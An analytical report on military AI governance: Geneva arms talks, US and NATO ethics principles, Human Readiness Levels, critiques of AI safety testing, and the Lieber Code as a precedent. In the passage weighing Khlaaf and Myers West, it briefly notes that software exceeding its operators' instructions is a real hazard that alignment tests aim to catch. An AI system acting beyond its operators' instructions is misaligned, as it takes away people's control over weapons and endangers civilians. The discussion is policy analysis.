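
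Nothing shows that the Geneva talks led to Ukraine's reported ban on fully autonomous attacks. Ukraine was also open to a new protocol, which suggests a possible link, but the war itself gives it other reasons for caution.

Talks and agreements may also have limited the spread of fully autonomous weapons. Campaigners say that armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflicts but not yet in large numbers, according to the Los Angeles Times. A decade of talks may have made defence ministries more cautious about being seen to use them. Technical limits are at least as good an explanation, since it is difficult for a weapon to recognise a target without human help, and many armed forces can get most of the benefit from target lock.

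Talks can also have slower effects that are hard to observe. The experts' text gives lawyers and officers a common description of an autonomous weapon, which could make national reviews easier to compare. Diplomats who have spent years on the subject may persuade their defence ministries to ask better questions. It is too early to see much effect from the September 2026 text or the Shenzhen meeting, because few large weapons programmes change direction within weeks.

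More specific evidence could appear over the next two years:

- **Procurement.** A contract for targeting software could require a minimum time for human review, or a record of what the reviewer checked, and cite an international commitment.
- **Doctrine.** The United States or China could publish an instruction that says which decisions a person must make.
- **Deployment.** A force could hold back a working autonomous weapon, or confine it to places without civilians, because of a promise to other states.
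- **Communication.** After an accident, one side could use the incident channel and the other could answer.

The Pentagon's revision of Directive 3000.09 is an early test of whether the Trump administration means the first of Bessent's three versions literally. If so, the new directive would have to be stricter than the existing one, which does not require a person to approve each attack.

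## When can military bodies help to set AI ethics and safety norms?

Armed forces and defence ministries, as well as diplomats, write rules on military AI. They can issue their own principles, engineering standards and manuals without a treaty or a rival's consent, and some of these rules later spread to allies, contractors and civilian agencies. But writing a norm, spreading it and obeying it are different tasks, and a military that does one well may do another badly.

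### The case for military standards

Conn (2025), in *The Role of “Everyone Else” in the International Effort Toward Responsible AI*, argues that armed forces could help to make civilian AI safer. Ariel Conn teaches computing ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder. She thinks governments regulate AI too slowly, and that technical organisations and militaries are the two groups best placed to influence it in the meantime. She makes four claims about militaries:

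- **They need reliable systems.** Commanders want to know that a system will work and why it went wrong when it doesn't. Civilian users want the same, but Conn says militaries are stricter because lives are at stake.
- **They face the gravest uses.** A debate about AI that excludes the military leaves out the deadliest uses and those most likely to violate human rights.
- **They share many applications with civilians.** Armed forces use AI for payroll, personnel, logistics and navigation, much as companies do.
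- **They want outside help.** Conn describes most militaries as desperate for technical expertise, so civilian engineers who worry about military AI can do more by advising them than by staying away.

She reasons that civilian standards could rise if civilian products had to meet military ones. She makes an exception for war, when armed forces may field new weapons too quickly and without proper testing.

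Her argument works well for payroll or navigation, where a military and a company want the same thing from the software. It is weaker for targeting, because a commander can be satisfied with a system that regularly endangers civilians. The exception for war is also too narrow, because the US Army had left a known fault in the Patriot uncorrected for years before it took the system to Iraq in 2003. Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania research centre that published Conn's essay, also published *Designing Lawful Military AI*, which states more bluntly that the assumption of sound engineering behind military decision-support systems "has proved false", and cites Gaza.

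Armed forces may also want civilian expertise without the limits civilians attach to it. The Pentagon kept using Anthropic's models while punishing the company for its conditions on their use. A supplier's contract terms differ from an engineer's advice, but civilians can influence military AI through both, and the Pentagon was clearly more open to the advice.

Conn helped produce some of the work she recommends. She led the project behind one of her main examples, a framework for defence AI, and was an expert adviser on *Responsible by Design* (2025), a report she cites from GC REAIM, a global commission on responsible military AI. She therefore knows first-hand how militaries develop such rules, but may view them more favourably than an outsider would.

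### Are armed forces lowering their own standards?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) agree with Conn that military engineering standards can influence civilian ones, but they fear that this influence could be harmful. They argue that power grids, police forces and border agencies could end up with weak tests for AI if armed forces accept such tests. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.

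Their argument starts with how engineers traditionally decide whether a system is safe enough. Society first decides how much risk it will tolerate from a particular use, which sets a risk threshold above which someone has to act. Engineers then collect evidence on whether the system stays below that threshold. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the first atomic bombs and later pioneered risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year for every million people. He believed that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate the risk and let others decide whether to accept it.

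Engineers can express such a threshold as a safety integrity level. At the lowest of the four levels, a system may fail between 1 and 10 per cent of the times it is needed. At the highest, it may fail no more than 0.01 per cent of those times. The error rate of about 10 per cent that Israeli officers reported for Lavender would be at the bottom of this scale. The comparison is rough, because the scale measures the failure of safety functions, not mistakes in a list of names.

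Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have kept this tradition's terms but changed their meanings.

| Term | Established meaning | Newer meaning, as Khlaaf and Myers West describe it | What the newer version can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Preventing a system from harming people or its surroundings | Making a model follow human intentions, or stopping dangerous capabilities from spreading | Harm from a system that does what its operators intended |
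| Safety case | An argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one use in one setting | A way to set targets, or an argument that a model will not cause a catastrophe | A numerical threshold and a defined setting |
| Red teaming | A realistic staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect it and respond | Prompting a model to produce harmful output | Weaknesses in the wider system and its users |
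| Testing and evaluation | Checks against the requirements of one application | General benchmarks, such as puzzles | Whether the system can do the actual job |

Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design for particular conditions, rather than vehicles in general. Similarly, a language model's score on general questions is little evidence of whether it can translate an intercepted phone call well enough for an officer to act on it.

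Weak tests do more damage when one program's output becomes another's input. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, Israeli forces used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted messages, although such models are known to perform poorly in Arabic. They write that the results may have reached the software that recommended targets. If three such steps were each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73 per cent of the time.

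Their main American example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate large AI models for defence. They say it tested general capabilities when it should have built on established safety practice, and was then replaced by a new unit for rapid experiments. They add that few details of the new unit's testing methods are public, so it is hard to know how far it abandoned the older ones.

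The criticism of general benchmarks is convincing, but the criticism of alignment tests goes too far, because software that exceeds its operators' instructions is a real hazard that traditional methods were not designed to find. An armed force should want both alignment tests and traditional ones. Older standards did not guarantee safety either. The US military already had a formal system-safety standard when the Vincennes and Patriot accidents happened.

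Khlaaf and Myers West are only partly right when they also credit democratic debate with producing the strict thresholds of the Cold War. In 1968, during an arms race and without any public debate, Pentagon officials required that a nuclear weapon caught in an accident, such as a fire or a plane crash, have less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear explosion. The case supports their more important claim, that a government can compete with a dangerous rival and still demand very safe weapons.

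### How the American principles spread to NATO

The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI began with a request to the Defense Innovation Board in 2018. The board consulted experts from industry, universities and government for 15 months, according to ASME's *Pentagon Adopts Ethical Artificial Intelligence Principles*, and submitted its recommendations in October 2019. Mark Esper, then the defence secretary, adopted five principles on 24 February 2020. They cover both combat and other uses, as JAIC's *AI Ethical Principles* (2021) explains. (The JAIC was the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.)

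The principles require military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means that the relevant staff understand how a system works and can audit it. "Governable" means, among other things, that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The Defense Innovation Board, an outside panel, proposed AI ethics principles to the Pentagon, which decided how much to accept and softened the wording before adopting them. The board had wanted people to remain responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems as well as for their development and use, according to ANSI's *Defense Innovation Board Report on AI Features Ethics Principles Recommendations* (2019). The final text, in the US Department of Defense's *A Closer Look*, leaves out outcomes and commits the department to "minimize" unintended bias, where the board had written "avoid".

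Rivalry was one of the reasons for writing the principles. The Defense Innovation Board argued for them partly on the grounds that the United States had to keep its competitive advantage in AI. Esper said that the country and its allies had to speed up their adoption of AI to "prevail on future battlefields", according to American Security Today's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*. These officials wanted the safety norms partly as a way to field AI faster.

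NATO's defence ministers agreed the alliance's first AI strategy on 21 October 2021 (NATO, 2021). Several of its six principles closely follow the American text.

| Subject | United States, 2020 | NATO, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | No separate principle | Use must follow humanitarian and human rights law, as applicable |
| Responsibility | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | The same phrase, plus "clear human responsibility" |
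| Understanding | Relevant staff understand the system and can audit it | Systems are "appropriately understandable and transparent" |
| Reliability | Tests of safety, security and effectiveness, within defined uses | Tests of safety, security and robustness, within defined uses |
| Control | Staff can switch off a system that misbehaves | The same, plus appropriate interaction between people and machines |
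| Bias | Deliberate steps to minimise it | Proactive steps to minimise it |

NATO wrote that it based its principles on its members' approaches and relevant international work. American influence is very likely because NATO's principles share phrases with the American ones, and Conn also writes that NATO built on the American principles. NATO strengthened the text in places, most obviously by adding a principle on lawfulness.

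To put the principles into practice, NATO set out plans in October 2022 for a review board, with one nominee from each member country, to write guidance and a certification standard. NATO expects its own project leaders to assess themselves periodically against the principles and to comply with the standard once the board issues it. The board's guidance is optional for member countries, and the board must avoid creating "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly. A later NATO strategy restates the six principles and calls for the alliance to use new AI, where applicable, as soon as possible.

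Britain adopted five AI ethics principles of its own in 2022. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1*, the internal rules that put its approach into practice, warns staff not to expect everything to be in place immediately and not to hinder essential research by accident. In its 2025 report on responsible AI, the ministry assessed how well it was applying such practices, but not their wider effects. A ministry could therefore score well on its procedures without showing that fewer systems had failed.

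Military leaders readily agreed to ethical principles for AI. The US Army's *AFC, AITF support DOD's ethical principles for AI* (2020) quotes the general in charge of the Army's AI task force, who "whole-heartedly" endorsed the American principles. Complying with them has been harder, as the Government Accountability Office's 2026 review of Pentagon projects found. Conn reports a similar problem outside the military, where researchers found that a code of ethics for computing professionals had no effect when organisations did nothing more than adopt it. She concludes that norms need active promotion and practical guidance.

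### Human readiness and the life of a system

A standard that specifies what engineers should check is easier to apply than a principle such as "responsible". The most promising example for military AI is the Human Readiness Level scale, which measures whether people can use a new system safely and effectively. It complements the Technology Readiness Level scale, which NASA created in the 1970s to show how mature a technology is.

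Both scales have nine levels, and a system should ideally move up both together. At level 4, engineers test the technology's components in a laboratory, while specialists in human behaviour try out parts of the user's task and compare possible designs. According to *A Primer on the Human Readiness Level Scale (ANSI/HFES 400-2021)*, a system reaches level 9 only when people have used it successfully in the full range of operating conditions and someone is systematically monitoring how they perform with it. Each level has entry and exit criteria, and engineers are supposed to document their evidence before moving up.

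The scale addresses a familiar cause of accidents. The Aegis system on the Vincennes was technically mature, but realistic tests with users should have exposed its confusing altitude display before the ship went to sea.

The scale took 15 years to go from proposal to adoption. Researchers first suggested it in 2010, and the American military worked on the idea without putting it into practice. Judi See, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories who works on nuclear deterrence, came across it in 2015 and studied whether it would help nuclear weapons programmes. In 2019 she formed a working group outside her regular duties. More than 30 experts from the military, industry, universities and government laboratories took part, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Setting standards*. They defined the levels in about a year and tested them on past cases. Two standards bodies, one for human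 factors and one for American standards in general, published the result in 2021.

By 2022 specialists were applying the scale to some work for the Army and the civilian Federal Aviation Administration, according to Johns Hopkins APL (2022). A Pentagon committee was still working out how the whole department could adopt it. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress then required the department to review the scale. The Pentagon's research and engineering office announced that the department had adopted the standard on 1 August 2025 (OUSD(R&E), *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels*, 2025).

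The best evidence of use comes from the Army, where Pamela Savage-Knepshield, a human factors engineer, has applied the scale to four software programmes for controlling artillery. The Federal Aviation Administration is now working out how to include the scale in its processes, after Congress told it to review the standard. This is close to the route Conn hopes for, except that civilian and military experts developed the scale together before the Pentagon adopted it. The Pentagon's adoption then gave others another reason to take it seriously. See, the scale's leading advocate, expects many contractors to follow because the Pentagon will write the scale into their contracts, as Censer reported in the magazine Aerospace America in 2026.

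It is too early to say whether the scale has prevented any accidents. Measuring readiness also doesn't oblige anyone to act on the result. The Army fielded an early Patriot interface even though it had done poorly in user tests. The Pentagon adopted the scale less than three months after Hegseth ordered deep cuts at its main testing office, so it gained a better measure of human readiness but lost many of the people who independently check new weapons. AI systems are also harder to assess because an update can change how they behave. In *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems*, Yalim and Handley (2025) examine how to apply the scale to such systems. Handley helped develop the scale.

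The framework that Conn led, *A Framework for Human Decision-Making* (2024), has not got as far. It comes from the standards association of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE SA), a professional body. It is a guide to the decisions people make throughout the life of an autonomous or intelligent military system, and is meant to help them identify what the law requires technically and who is responsible at each point. An earlier IEEE group had catalogued the ethical and technical challenges of autonomous weapons, and Conn says that nine of the ten categories also apply to civilian AI.

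Covering a system's whole life is useful because early decisions can limit what people can do later. If designers leave out a way to recall a weapon, a commander cannot call it back, however good the rules of engagement are. But the framework is a white paper, so nobody has to follow it. IEEE SA lists no standards or active projects from the group that wrote it, and there is no public evidence that an armed force has adopted it.

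The general idea has military support. In *The Need for A Lifecycle Approach to AI-Enhanced Autonomy*, Shanahan (2025) urged the Pentagon to adopt a single framework covering a system from the first legal questions to its retirement, though he did not mention the IEEE's version. He was still making this case in September 2025, which suggests that the Pentagon had no such framework then.

### Have officers shaped any rules on AI?

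Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, is the best-known officer involved in writing norms for AI. He directed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center when the Pentagon adopted its ethical principles, and presented them to the press with the department's chief information officer. His centre coordinated efforts to put the principles into practice. The public record doesn't show how much of the wording came from him or other officers rather than the civilian board.

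Since retiring, he has proposed more specific rules. The clearest is "no first use in combat", which would require a force to try an advanced AI system in training, exercises and war games before using it in battle. He also wants independent teams to attack systems in tests, and command lawyers to review the systems early and often. China and Russia are central to his case. He wants the Pentagon to adopt autonomous systems faster, and argues that greater speed makes failure more damaging.

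"No first use in combat" would be a useful norm because it is short and a commander would know whether a unit had broken it. But it would be hard to keep in a war like Ukraine's, where engineers change drones within weeks and the front is the main test site. Shanahan himself lists "field to learn" among his priorities, which is compatible with the norm only if most of the learning happens in exercises.

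Officers had a more direct role in the Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine, since military staffs largely write joint doctrine. The doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI but also foresees completely autonomous systems. Officers' expertise can make a rule more practical without making it more restrictive. There is no equally clear public case of military lawyers writing a new limit on AI that their own force then followed.

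### A code written during a war

The most influential example of military norm-setting comes from the American Civil War. In 1862 the Union army was expanding rapidly, and many of its officers had little training and did not know how to treat guerrillas, prisoners or civilians in occupied territory. General Henry Halleck, the Union's general-in-chief and the author of a book on international law, turned for guidance to Francis Lieber, a Columbia College professor who had fought against Napoleon.

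That December the War Department appointed Lieber and four generals to draft a code. President Lincoln approved it, and the army issued it on 24 April 1863 as General Orders No. 100. Its 157 articles prohibited torture and poison, required humane treatment of prisoners and protected captured Black soldiers from enslavement. The code allowed only measures that were both lawful and necessary to win the war.

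Lieber believed that short, hard wars were more humane, so his code allowed armies to starve unarmed enemies to hasten a surrender. It also allowed a commander, in extreme circumstances, to refuse to take prisoners if holding them would endanger his own troops.

Lieber's code spread widely. The Swiss jurist Johann Bluntschli drew on it for his own code in 1868, and so did the delegates who met in Brussels in 1874 to draft an international declaration on the laws of war. States never ratified that declaration, but it became the basis for the Hague rules on land warfare of 1899 and 1907. Diplomats also improved on Lieber's work, for example by including in the Hague rules a ban on declaring that an army will take no prisoners.

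Armies obeyed the code much less consistently. Confederate leaders denounced it and refused to treat Black soldiers as ordinary prisoners of war. Lincoln threatened to retaliate, but in April 1864 Confederate troops killed many Black soldiers who were trying to surrender at Fort Pillow in Tennessee. The code also gave Union commanders great freedom to decide what was necessary. Between 1899 and 1902, American officers in the Philippines cited its harsher passages to justify their treatment of civilians during a guerrilla war.

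The Lieber Code shows that an army can write lasting norms during a major war. But Lieber could draw on centuries of legal writing and long experience of how armies treat prisoners. Nobody has comparable experience of how AI targeting models fail, so a good AI standard needs tests as well as legal scholarship.

### Which conditions matter?

Five conditions might help a military body set norms: time and staff free from immediate fighting, political backing, independent scrutiny, freedom to publish, and an expectation that rivals will reciprocate.

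| | US and NATO principles | Human Readiness Levels | IEEE framework | Lieber Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time and staff | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the drafters |
| Political backing | Strong at first | Yes, from Congress | No sign of it | Yes, from Lincoln |
| Independent scrutiny of use | Some | Unclear | None known | Little |
| Freedom to publish | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expected reciprocity | Not required | Not required | Not required | Important for prisoners |
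| Did it spread? | Yes | Starting to | No sign of it | Yes, over decades |
| Did forces obey? | Unevenly | Too early to tell | No evidence of use | Unevenly |

Political backing is the clearest difference between the norms that spread and the one that didn't. Experts wrote the IEEE framework and anyone could read about it, but no defence secretary or legislature told a force to use it. However, four cases are too few to prove that backing is decisive, and the framework is only two years old. Governments can also withdraw their support. CNAS's *To Compete with China on Military AI, U.S. Should Set the Standards* (2025) contrasts the Biden administration's close attention to global norms for military AI with the Trump administration's July 2025 AI plan, which largely ignored them.

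Publishing a norm helps it spread because foreign armies and civilian agencies can then copy it. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine may contain sensible warnings about AI, but other forces can't easily adopt them without reading them. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a force is obeying its own rules.

Independent scrutiny is the condition that matters most for compliance and the one these cases meet least well. NATO asks its project leaders to assess themselves. The Pentagon's weak monitoring of its AI projects became public because outside auditors asked about it. Without such auditors, a military can endorse a principle for years before anyone discovers that its projects don't follow it. Khlaaf and Myers West would add that auditors need a number to check against, such as a maximum error rate for a particular use.

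Peace helps military bodies write norms, but they can also write them during a war. The United States was still fighting in Afghanistan when it adopted its AI principles, and the Union army issued its code ten weeks before the Battle of Gettysburg. In both cases the drafters were far from the fighting and had months to work. A country fighting for survival may not be able to spare its best engineers for that long. Peace matters more for technical standards, which need trials with users and repeated revision. It matters most for getting commanders to follow the rules, because war gives them strong reasons to skip a test or shorten a review.

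A military can adopt some norms whatever its rivals do. Making its software easier to use benefits it even if its enemy does nothing, so it can adopt Human Readiness Levels alone. But it has less reason to keep a limit that takes away an advantage in battle, such as a minimum time for reviewing each target, if it expects the enemy to ignore the same limit. Naval officers solved this problem in the Incidents at Sea Agreement by negotiating directly with their rivals over conduct that both sides could see.
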